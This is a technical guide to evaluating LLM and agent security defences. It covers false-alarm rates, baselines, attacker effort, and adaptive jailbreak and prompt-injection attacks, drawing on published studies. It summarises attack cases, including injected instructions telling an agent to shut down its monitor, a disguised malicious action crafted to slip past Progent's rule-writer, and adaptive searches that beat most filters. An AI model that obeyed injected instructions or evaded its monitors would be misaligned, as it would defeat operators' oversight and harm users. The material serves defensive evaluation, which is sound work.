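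A false alarm doesn't always stop an agent from completing its task, because it may be able to recover. With an agent running GLM-5.2, Argus raised an alert in 27.9% of harmless runs, but task completion fell only from 98.4% to 97.6%. When a chatbot filter blocks a message, the model has no such chance to recover. An evaluation therefore needs both the false positive rate (FPR) and utility.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

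If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a filter with an FPR of 1% blocks about 100 harmless requests for every attack it receives, even though it correctly allows 99% of harmless requests.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If π is the share of requests that are attacks, known as the base rate, then

precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

For a filter that catches 90% of attacks and has an FPR of 1%, the results are:

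| Share of requests that are attacks | False alarms per real attack | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.9% |

The filter is the same in every row. Evaluations tend to resemble the first row more than the last. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None varied that share.

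Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors of their own. When 2% of sessions contained an attack, one detector raised about 12 false alerts for every correct one, a precision of 7.6%. Precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks.

Operators rarely know the base rate exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. Whether 100 false alarms are too many depends on how much work each one creates. A user can confirm a payment in a few seconds, but an analyst who must investigate every alert may soon start ignoring them.

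### What the area under the curve leaves out

Many detectors score each request and flag those that score above a threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An operator has to choose one threshold, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee good performance there. Consider two invented detectors:

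- Detector A scores 90% of attacks above every harmless request and the other 10% below every harmless request. Its AUC is 0.90, and it catches 90% of attacks with no false alarms.
- Detector B scores every attack above 95% of harmless requests but below the remaining 5%. Its AUC is 0.95, but at an FPR of 1% it catches no attacks at all.

Detector B has the higher AUC and would be useless to an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms.

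Real detectors also miss attacks despite a high AUC. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on the text of agent sessions, and it had an AUC of 0.999. At a threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, it missed 24% of the attacks in the test data. On a second benchmark, its AUC fell to 0.520, and it flagged nothing at the same threshold.

Evaluators should report the true positive rate at a false positive rate the operator could accept. *Passing the Test You Trained On* uses a false positive rate of 1%, but sets the threshold on the same harmless data used in the test. As the study acknowledges, this favours the detectors, since an operator must choose the threshold in advance.

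It also helps to know how badly a detector misjudged the attacks it missed. For each missed attack, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) subtracts the detector's estimated probability of an attack from 1, then averages the results. If the average is close to 1, the detector was confident that those attacks were harmless, and a slightly lower threshold won't catch them.

### Detection before and after the harm

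A detector that scores agent sessions after they have finished can recognise every attack without preventing any, so its TPR does not measure the number of attacks prevented. Abbasi and colleagues score sessions this way, so a TPR of 77% means that an analyst would learn about 77% of the hijacked sessions. By then the agent may already have sent money or leaked a file. Such a detector can still help the operator limit the damage and close the route the attacker used.

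Kashyap and colleagues avoid this confusion by counting an attack as successful even if Argus detects it afterwards. Argus can prevent harm because it pauses certain operations, such as sending data over the network, until it has checked them, while others, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately. Similarly, the chatbot system that Yin and colleagues describe starts generating an answer while it checks the request, but shows the user nothing until the check is complete.

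An attack can also go undetected but fail. In one group of tests, the attacker's instructions told the agent to shut Argus down. Argus detected 9 of 15 attempts with GLM-5.2 and 11 of 15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none succeeded because the agent had no permission to stop Argus. Evaluators should report attacks blocked in time separately from attacks detected later. Where an action can be reversed, they should also report how long detection took, because an alert after ten minutes is useful if the bank can cancel a transfer within an hour.

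### Delay and computing cost

Evaluators should report delay and computing cost separately because a developer can reduce one without reducing the other. In the system that Yin and colleagues describe, the checks run at the same time as the model, so the user waits roughly as long as the slower of the two takes, but the operator pays for both. Evaluators should measure delay on harmless requests, since these make up most of the traffic.

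A cheap first check can reduce the computing cost by deciding which requests need an expensive one. If the first check costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and a share e of requests goes on to the second, then

average cost per request = c₁ + e × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues built a system in which the first classifier used about a third as much computing power as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. On average, the system therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computing power needed to run the second classifier on everything. In a later version, the first check reused calculations that the protected model had already made, which took almost no extra computation, and passed on 5.5% of traffic. The whole system used 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation of classifiers.

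A defence's reported latency also depends on which part of the system evaluators time. Kashyap and colleagues report that Argus takes 21.2 milliseconds on average to attach itself to an agent. This happens once per session, and the figure excludes the time an operation spends waiting for a verdict, which sometimes requires a call to another language model.

### Effort until the first success

An ordinary ASR counts an attack that succeeds at once the same as one that needs the whole budget. Suppose attackers achieve 50 of 100 goals against each of two defences, with up to 100 queries per goal. Each success takes one query against the first defence and 90 against the second. Both defences have an ASR of 50%, but the second makes the attacker work much harder.

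Effort metrics measure this difference in queries, hours or money. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures the time to the first jailbreak with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Here the survivors are goals that the attacker hasn't achieved when the budget runs out. A simple summary counts each unachieved goal as if it had taken the full budget. In the example, this gives an average of 50.5 queries per goal for the first defence and 95 for the second.

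Averaging the number of queries over only the successful attacks is misleading, because it can make a strong defence look very weak. For example, if a defence stops every attack except five easy ones that succeed at the first query, its average is one query.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead gives less credit to successes that take more steps. In its experiments, even an attack that needs every permitted step to succeed gets at least 80% of full credit. The researchers chose the size of this reduction, which makes the score harder to interpret than a number of queries.

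Measuring an attack's cost in money makes it easier to relate to a real attacker's resources. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of the harmful requests in a subject area. It assumes the attacker screens candidate jailbreaks cheaply and pays for a full test only of the promising ones. The estimate depends on the model's price as well as its security, so a price cut would make an unchanged model look less secure.

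For human attackers, Cunningham and colleagues report the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries and the hours needed to find them. They count a vulnerability as serious if one attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the previous generation of classifiers, and one in 198,000 against the newest system, after 30 hours of work. The rate fell by almost three quarters, but a single discovery is little evidence of a real improvement. At the previous generation's rate, testers would find 3.7 on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time.

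Attacker effort is more informative than ASR when attackers will eventually achieve nearly every goal, or almost none, because ASR then barely differs between defences. Effort also matters when an operator can suspend accounts that make repeated attempts. It matters less once someone has published a working attack, because others can easily copy it.

### The Security Cube study

Xu and colleagues examined 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 assessed jailbreaks by success rate alone. In response, they developed the Security Cube, a framework with separate metrics for attacks, defences and judges. Their May 2026 study covers 13 attacks, 5 defences and 4 automated judges by its main count, although an appendix describes 7 judges. They used 200 harmful goals and made more than 48,000 attempts.

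The framework has three defence metrics. Overhead is the extra text processed (in tokens), time and memory that the defence requires. Utility change is the difference in performance on ordinary tasks. The defence success rate (DSR) is the relative fall in ASR:

DSR = (ASR without the defence − ASR with it) ÷ ASR without the defence

Kashyap and colleagues define DSR differently, as 1 − ASR. With GLM-5.2, Argus lowered the ASR from 56.8% to 36.9%, which is a DSR of 63% by the 1 − ASR formula and 35% by the Security Cube's. The 1 − ASR formula would give the undefended agent a DSR of 43%.

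The relative version can also mislead. Xu and colleagues tested SelfReminder, which adds safety instructions to the system prompt, on a small Llama 3 model. Its DSR was 100% against an attack called BON and 78% against one called PAIR. But without the defence, BON had achieved only 11% of goals and PAIR 37%. SelfReminder therefore lowered the ASR by 11 percentage points for BON and by 29 for PAIR, even though its DSR was lower against PAIR.

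The study's attack results show how much ASR leaves out. Instability here means how much the outcome varies when an attacker repeats the same attack with the same goal. Transfer ASR is the success rate of prompts written for one model and used on another.

| Attack | Average ASR | Instability | Tokens used | Transfer ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 0.44 | 5,682 | 32.3% |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 0.03 | 444,005 | 43.4% |
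| CodeAttacker | 54.6% | 0.06 | 889 | 18.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 52.2% | 0.24 | 15,959 | 7.8% |
| PAP | 48.6% | 0.20 | 13,790 | 35.8% |

ReNeLLM has the highest ASR but the least consistent results. LLM-Adaptive does slightly better than CodeAttacker but uses about 500 times as many tokens. GPTFuzzer has a higher ASR than PAP, yet PAP's prompts are more than four times as likely to work on another model. Evaluators who choose attacks by ASR alone could therefore leave out those that a real attacker might prefer because they use fewer tokens or work on other models.

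Most of the instability figures match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results, which is zero whether the attack succeeds every time or fails every time. An attack with low instability is therefore reliable only if its ASR is also high.

The defences' results also varied between attacks, and an average over attacks would hide their failures. Hidden State Guard, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity, stopped every previously successful attack in most of the tests. But its DSR against ActorBreaker, an attack spread over several turns, was only 32% on one model and 46% on the other. LlamaGuard, a separate model that checks for harmful content, had a DSR of 100% against BON on Llama 3 and 0% against PAIR.

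Including delay, token use and new errors changed the comparison again. Aligner, which rewrites answers, added almost 30 seconds of delay and made some correct answers wrong. CircuitBreaker, which changes the model through further training, added 0.2 seconds of delay and no tokens.

Xu and colleagues measured utility with logic, mathematics and questions about American football. A filter that refused every harmless question about chemistry or computer security would not lower scores on those tasks, so their finding that most defences barely affect utility doesn't rule out needless refusals.

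### A minimum set of metrics

Evaluators can add to this set, but leaving out an item would leave a common failure undetected.

| Metric | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Success of each attack type with and without the defence, as raw counts and with the attacker's budget | Readers can calculate absolute and relative reductions themselves |
| Result for the most successful attack method within each type | A good average can conceal a method that the defence doesn't stop |
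| Legitimate tasks completed without an attack | The defence may damage ordinary work |
| Attacked runs in which the user's task succeeds and the attacker fails | Stopping the attack may also stop the user |
| FPR on ordinary requests and on harmless requests that resemble attacks | Easy examples understate needless refusals |
| For a detector, TPR at a threshold fixed in advance, and precision at several base rates | AUC doesn't show how many attacks the operator will miss or how many alarms will be false |
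| Attacks blocked before the harm, separately from those detected afterwards | Only the former count as prevention |
| Queries, hours or money until the first success, including failed attempts | Two defences with the same ASR can demand very different effort |
| Added delay and computing cost per request | Operators may switch off a defence that is too slow or expensive |

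## Setting up the undefended baseline and fair comparisons

If the defended system differs from the baseline in any other way, such as using a newer model, the measured effect of the defence includes the effect of that difference. Researchers call each version of the system tested an arm, as in a clinical trial. The smallest evaluation has two arms, and a thorough one adds arms for rival defences and partial versions of the new defence.

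### What must stay the same in every arm

Apart from the defence itself, every arm should have the same:

- model version, down to the dated release
- system prompt, except for any safety instructions that are part of the defence
- tools and tool descriptions
- attack goals and legitimate tasks
- sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is
- attack budget, including what the attacker can see
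- judge and criterion of success

Using the same goals throughout also allows a paired test, which compares the arms goal by goal.

Borrowing a baseline from an earlier publication can break several of these conditions at once. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used prompt injection benchmark with simulated banking, workplace chat, travel and office tools. Attacks on an undefended agent running GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time. *Progent* (2025) reported 39.9% for an undefended agent using the same model and benchmark. Differences in the model release, benchmark version or attack details may explain the gap. If *Progent* had used the older figure, its defence would have appeared to stop almost eight more attacks in every hundred.

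The order of testing can matter too. Luo and Han point out that a provider may tighten its filters on an account that repeatedly violates its policies. Evaluators who finish the undefended arm first may therefore run the defended arm on a more restricted account and credit the defence with attacks that the provider's filters blocked. Alternating between arms reduces this risk. Yin and colleagues did this when they measured delay, so that a busy period on the server would not slow only one defence.

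The same judge can make more mistakes in one arm than in another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe way of responding for harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A defence that rewrites answers could cause the same problem, so evaluators should check the judge's errors separately in each arm.

Some defences can't run without changes to the rest of the system. CaMeL has a model write a program from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. The program has to process each tool's output, so the model needs to know the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds these formats to the tool descriptions. An ordinary agent doesn't need them but might still benefit, so the undefended baseline should use the longer descriptions too.

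### What "undefended" can mean

A language model with no filter around it usually still has its safety training. Evaluators can remove different amounts of protection from the baseline, and what the comparison measures depends on how much they remove.

Removing one layer and keeping the rest measures what that layer adds to the product. Removing all the outer layers, such as filters, permission limits and safety instructions, measures their joint effect on a model that still has its safety training. A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It gives the best idea of what an attacker could get with no protection, but usually only the developer has access to one.

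Suppose that the office assistant's supplier has a helpful-only version of the model and runs the same 100 jailbreak goals on it:

| System | Jailbreak goals achieved, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no filter | 90 |
| Safety-trained model, no filter | 20 |
| Safety-trained model with the filter | 10 |

The supplier could accurately say that its safety training and filter together cut successful jailbreaks from 90 to 10. But a customer deciding whether to pay for the filter needs to know that adding it to the trained model cut them from 20 to 10. The 70-point difference between the models with and without safety training is only an estimate of what that training achieves, because it may have changed the model in other ways.

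For prompt injection, a helpful-only model is a poor baseline, because ignoring injected instructions is a different skill from refusing harmful requests. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead simulates a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the model had obeyed every injected instruction. Some attacks on the undefended system still failed, in some cases because the malicious call ran before the agent had fetched the data the call needed, and the benchmark counts only completed attacks. This baseline tests the outer defence by itself and can't be used to predict how often a real model would obey an injection.

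### Which arms to include

Two arms can show that a defence has an effect. Further arms help readers decide whether it is worth having.

| Arm | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No outer defence | How often do attacks succeed against the model alone? |
| A simple, cheap defence | Is the new defence worth its extra cost? |
| The best existing defence | Is the new defence an improvement? |
| Each layer alone | What can each layer stop? |
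| The full stack with one layer removed | Does that layer still add anything? |
| The full stack | What protection will users have? |

A simple defence often achieves much of the improvement. Yin and colleagues measured attack success rates averaged over nine sets of jailbreaks: 23.7% with no defence, 9.7% with an optimised safety reminder in the system prompt, and 3.3% with their own filter, DoubtProbe. The reminder lowered the average by 14.0 points, compared with 20.4 for DoubtProbe. DoubtProbe may still be worth the extra resources, since it let through about a third as many attacks as the reminder, but comparing it only with no defence would have made its advantage look much larger.

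When comparing a new defence with the best existing one, evaluators should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as a tie. *Bounded Agents* did this in a comparison with Progent, using the same model and two runs of each test. It set a margin of two percentage points for task completion under attack, and Progent finished 1.6 points ahead. No attack succeeded against either defence, so the test couldn't show which was more secure.

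The effects of separate layers don't simply add up. Luo and Han tested two filters that check a model's answers. Llama Guard 3 cut attack success by 67.0% on average and WildGuard by 70.8%. If the filters had missed attacks independently, using both would have cut attack success by roughly 90%, since 33.0% × 29.2% is about 10%. The actual reduction was 83.7%, which suggests that the filters often miss the same attacks.

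Testing each layer alone also doesn't show whether the full stack needs it. One of Luo and Han's recommended combinations cut attack success by 94.6% and added 0.48 seconds to each response. Another, which included two more components, a safety reminder and a third answer filter, cut attack success by 97.4% and added 2.16 seconds. Because both components were added at once, we can't tell which one produced the improvement or the delay. A test arm with only one of the two would separate their effects.

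*Can CaMeLs Talk?* includes such an intermediate arm for multi-agent systems. The first arm has no CaMeL, the second runs CaMeL separately on each agent, and the third also restricts communication between the agents. Comparing the second and third arms isolates the effect of those restrictions.

### Absolute and relative reduction

The absolute reduction is the fall in ASR in percentage points. The relative reduction divides that fall by the ASR without the defence, as the Security Cube's defence success rate does. For the office assistant's filter, the counts give:

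| | Without the defence, of 100 | With the defence, of 100 | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 40 | 4 | 36 points | 90% |
| Jailbreaks | 20 | 10 | 10 points | 50% |
| Data extraction | 2 | 2 | 0 points | 0% |

The absolute reduction is more useful for deciding whether to install the filter, because it gives the number of attacks prevented. The filter would stop about 360 of every 1,000 injections like those in the test, and about 100 of every 1,000 jailbreaks. The relative reduction is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the filter stops. It is a better guide to how the filter might perform on another model, if the filter stops a similar share there.

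Relative reductions can distort averages because they don't show how successful each attack was on the baseline. Luo and Han average relative reductions over several attacks, so a nearly harmless attack can affect their average as much as a very effective one. If an attack never succeeds on the baseline, its relative reduction is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

### Floor effects

The extraction test has a floor effect, meaning the baseline success rate is so close to zero that the filter has little room to lower it. If the filter had halved the success rate from 2% to 1%, a test of 100 goals would still find two or more successes about 26% of the time. Zero successes would also have been weak evidence that the filter works, since a useless filter would produce that result about 13% of the time. The report should say that the test couldn't measure the filter's effect on extraction.

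One of Yin and colleagues' nine sets of jailbreaks never succeeded, even on the undefended model. It had a success rate of zero against every defence, so including it lowered every average success rate without helping to distinguish the defences.

A baseline can also be low because the agent is incompetent. In the *AgentDojo* tests, attacks on an undefended agent running Command-R+ succeeded 0.95% of the time, compared with 47.7% for GPT-4o. But Command-R+ completed 25% of ordinary tasks, while GPT-4o completed 69%. Many attacks probably failed because the agent couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. A more capable model that tried to follow them just as often could be much less secure.

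If attacks rarely succeed against the undefended model, evaluators can use stronger attacks, allow more attempts or test a weaker model. In trial runs, Luo and Han found that attacks on the most advanced commercial models almost never succeeded. They measured their defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 instead, then checked three recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where attack success fell by 85% to 100%. Stronger attacks are usually the better option because evaluators can then test the system that people will use.

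### Progent and CaMeL on different baselines

Progent limits which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent works, and ordinary software blocks any call the rules don't allow. The software also detects updates that would give the agent more freedom and asks the user to approve them. Progent's main tests assume a careless user who approves everything.

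Progent was first tested on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on selected tasks from three of AgentDojo's four settings.

| Agent's model and benchmark | ASR without Progent | ASR with Progent | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | 66.4 points | 94% |
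| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | 38.9 points | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, part of AgentDojo | 25.8% | 4.2% | 21.6 points | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, AgentDojo | 6.8% | 0.5% | 6.3 points | 93% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, AgentDojo | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 points | 94% |

Progent reduces attack success rates by 4.5 to 66.4 percentage points, depending on the agent. The relative reductions vary much less, from 84% to 97%. The agents with the lowest final attack success rates had the smallest absolute reductions, because their models already resisted most attacks. A developer choosing a defence for Claude Sonnet 4 should therefore expect Progent to prevent about six attacks in every hundred, although the figure in its best-known result is almost 39.

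The 84% is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. GPT-4o wrote the rules in the developers' tests, while the small Qwen model wrote its own. The agent was also weaker, and there were fewer tasks.

Part of the difference in absolute reduction comes from the choice of settings. In the office setting, no attack succeeded in any arm, and Narisetty and colleagues included those zeros in their average. Without the office setting, attack success falls from 38.7% to 6.4%, an absolute reduction of 32 percentage points instead of 22. The relative reduction is 84% either way.

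In the office setting, there were no successful attacks for Progent to prevent, but it still cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 56.3% to 28.5%. Over all three settings, completion fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and Progent required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Progent's developers had found little or no loss of utility with stronger models.

A defence's utility also needs a baseline. In CaMeL's original evaluation, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, while the undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many input tokens. *SecureClaw* (2026) later ran adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on the full AgentDojo benchmark. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while Progent let 24 attacks through and completed 59 tasks.

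Only an undefended run of the same agent can separate CaMeL's effect on the score from the agent's own limitations. Undefended agents in the 2024 AgentDojo tests completed between 25% and 78% of tasks, depending on the model. The 54-point gap between CaMeL's new score of 30% and the old baseline of 84% therefore should not be attributed to CaMeL alone.

### Fresh attacks for each arm

To keep the attack budget equal, each arm should have its own search for attacks, with the same method, time and number of queries. Prompts optimised against the undefended system shouldn't just be reused on the defended one, where they may fail only because the attacker never adjusted them.

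*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, shows how comparing success rates from different attacks can mislead. It tested PIGuard, an injection filter, on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it. AutoDojo's own attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against the filtered agent, which was more often than the fixed attack succeeded without the filter. Comparing those two figures would suggest that PIGuard makes the agent less secure. The right baseline for the 8.2% is the success rate of AutoDojo's attacks on the unfiltered agent. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

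Narisetty and colleagues wrote one attack by hand to exploit Progent. It presented the malicious action as a routine, authorised step so that the model writing the rules would permit it. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, but they couldn't check because they used this attack only with Progent switched on. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on the undefended agent. If the handwritten attack had done much worse than that, its low success rate against Progent would be due more to the weakness of the attack than to the defence.

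Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks suited to a particular defence. They argue that choosing attacks to beat one defence would look like cherry-picking, and that trying every attack on every defence would cost too much. Searching for attacks separately in each arm avoids the appearance of cherry-picking, since every defence faces the same effort, but it is expensive. A team with little money could search separately in only the two or three arms that matter most to its claim.

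### When the test requests are harmless

A high baseline can mean the system is insecure, or that the test counts acceptable answers as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. Without a jailbreak, the models in that study answered between 31% and 52% of the requests, and as many as 94% in some categories. Many of the requests were ordinary questions, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully.

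Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could do something forbidden. Llama 3 refused the one request that would clearly have broken the policy if answered, yet the original study reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

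Harmless requests in a test set can also reverse the ranking of defences. Suppose 30 of 100 test requests are harmless, and the undefended model answers all 30 and ten of the harmful ones. Its apparent ASR is 40%. A perfect filter would block the ten harmful answers and leave the other 30, for an ASR of 30%. A filter that blocked everything would score 0% and rank above the perfect filter.

Before the test, someone should check that a full answer to each request would break the written policy. Luo and Han describe a dataset, GuidedBench, that keeps only requests that modern models refuse when asked directly. This removes many harmless requests, but it could also remove dangerous requests that the models wrongly answer, and the evaluation ought to find those failures.

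### When the rival defences are weak

A new defence can look impressive because its developers compared it with poor versions of the alternatives. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found this problem in research on defences against membership inference.

The standard defence, DP-SGD, limits how much each training example can influence the model and adds random noise during training. Enough noise gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy but makes the model less accurate. Other defences give up the guarantee and are designed to keep the model more accurate. Aerni and colleagues studied five of them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. No earlier evaluation of these five had compared the defence with a DP-SGD model that was more than 80% accurate.

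That comparison was unfair to DP-SGD because only DP-SGD had to provide a meaningful privacy guarantee. Aerni and colleagues removed this requirement. They reduced the noise until the guarantee was worthless, used modern training techniques and reached 91% accuracy. They also tuned the five other defences to protect privacy as well as possible while staying at least 88% accurate. The defences with accuracy similar to DP-SGD's leaked at least 5.5 times as much, measured by the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Two were slightly more accurate, at 92% to 93%, but leaked far more. The experiments used only one dataset, so the size of the gap may differ on others.

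Aerni and colleagues also adapted the attack to each defence. One defence, HAMP, disguises how confident the model is in its answers. The standard attack, which relies on that confidence, identified only 2.1% of training records, but an attack that used only the predicted labels identified almost three times as many. The ranking of the defences changed when the researchers concentrated on the records most likely to leak, such as mislabelled images. DFKD had looked like one of the most private defences on average, but the attack identified 72.2% of its most vulnerable records, the second-worst result of the five.

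Sometimes a rival defence performs badly because of how evaluators set it up. In tests by Yin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 blocked 83% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of chatbot answers. When Luo and Han used it to check answers to AlpacaEval, it lowered their utility score by only 4.1%. Blocking most of the instructions would have lowered the score far more, so the teams' configurations probably account for much of the difference. Evaluators should therefore try to reproduce each rival's published results before comparing against it, put as much effort into tuning it as they put into their own defence, and report any result they couldn't reproduce.

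## Making the attacks strong enough for a low success rate to mean something

An attack success rate (ASR) of 2% can mean that the defence stops almost every attack, or that the attacks were too weak to get past it. A fair baseline doesn't show which is true, because an attack can work well on an undefended system and still fail against a defence that a better attacker would beat.

*AutoDojo*, for example, tested the injection filter PIGuard on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. A static attack, meaning one fixed in advance, never got past the filter. Adaptive attacks, which a program revised according to whether earlier attempts on the filtered agent had worked, succeeded 28.0% of the time. Without the filter, the same program succeeded 52.4% of the time. PIGuard therefore cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by nearly half, whereas the static test had suggested that it stops every attack.

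### What researchers learned from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem first. Some defences disrupt the calculation that attackers use to decide how to change each pixel, for instance by adding randomness, but altered images that fool the classifier still exist. This is called gradient masking. The usual attack fails, so the defence looks strong until someone searches for those images in another way.

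In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of such mistakes. Its central advice is to attack the specific defence under test. Running well-known attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. Evaluators should ask why the new defence might stop an existing attack, then change the attack to get around that. Carlini and colleagues call it a "bare minimum" for a defence to resist an attacker who doesn't know about it. They also warn against following their list mindlessly, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

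The advice led more researchers to test their defences adaptively, but their tests did not always find the attacks that worked. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no developers tested their defences adaptively in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them, cutting accuracy well below what the developers had reported. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

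Many of those developers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. Readers therefore learn very little from the statement "we tested adaptive attacks" alone. Evaluators should also explain how they thought the defence might fail and how they changed the attack as a result.

### The Attacker Moves Second

By October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, developers of language model defences had largely gone back to static tests. Some ran automated attacks, but usually with small budgets and no adjustment to the defence. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences of four kinds:

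- prompts that remind the model of its real task or of its safety rules (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO)
- further training on examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign)
- filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor)
- checks that rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know (Data Sentinel and MELON)

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences with four families of attack: gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. For example, MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2%, but automated search reached 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, the attacks succeeded on every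 goal.

Seven of the defences faced the same search on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. These are the results for two of the models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
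| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so the test could not measure any improvement from adding one. A developer who relied on that test could have reported a perfect score for any of the seven defences.

PIGuard did best, and its 71% attack success rate is a real improvement on 100%. However, the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

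Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences. They kept to each defence's original benchmark where they could, so results for different defences often come from different tests. Even the figures in the table are not strictly comparable. The researchers dropped some goals for Protect AI because its filter removed the text the attacker was trying to steal, which may be why Protect AI appears to do worse than no defence. They also ran the search only once per scenario, although its results vary a lot between runs.

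### People against automated search

The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which defence, if any, was in place. Between them they beat all 40 challenges.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This partly compares many people's attempts with a single run of the search. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is good evidence that automated search misses attacks that people can find, but weaker evidence that a typical skilled person does better than a program.

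The contest also shows why evaluators shouldn't use the share of successful submissions as an ASR. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. On another task, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. It's more likely that different people entered the two versions, or that entrants had learned from one before trying the other, than that the defences helped the attackers. Counting the scenarios that anyone beat avoids this problem.

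### A procedure for testing

The evidence supports working from cheap attacks to expensive ones.

**Static attacks** serve as a smoke test, a quick check that catches obvious faults. If a defence fails here, the developers can fix it before anyone pays for harder tests. They can also rerun the same attacks after every update to check that the defence still stops them.

In an **automated adaptive attack**, a program proposes an attack, observes the result and revises it. The program should receive everything the threat model lets an attacker see, and it should run separately against each defence. *APEX* (2026) does this, so each defence faces an attack optimised against it. *RATION* (2026) instead optimised attacks against its own defence and replayed them on rival defences, which it acknowledges may understate the rivals' weaknesses.

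Testing a defence with one attack program is rarely enough. AutoDojo compared its own attack with four earlier ones, giving each the same budget. Its attack had a 33.4% success rate against a filter called DataFilter, while the best of the earlier attacks had 5.7%. But one of the earlier attacks did better against DRIFT, a defence that limits the agent's actions.

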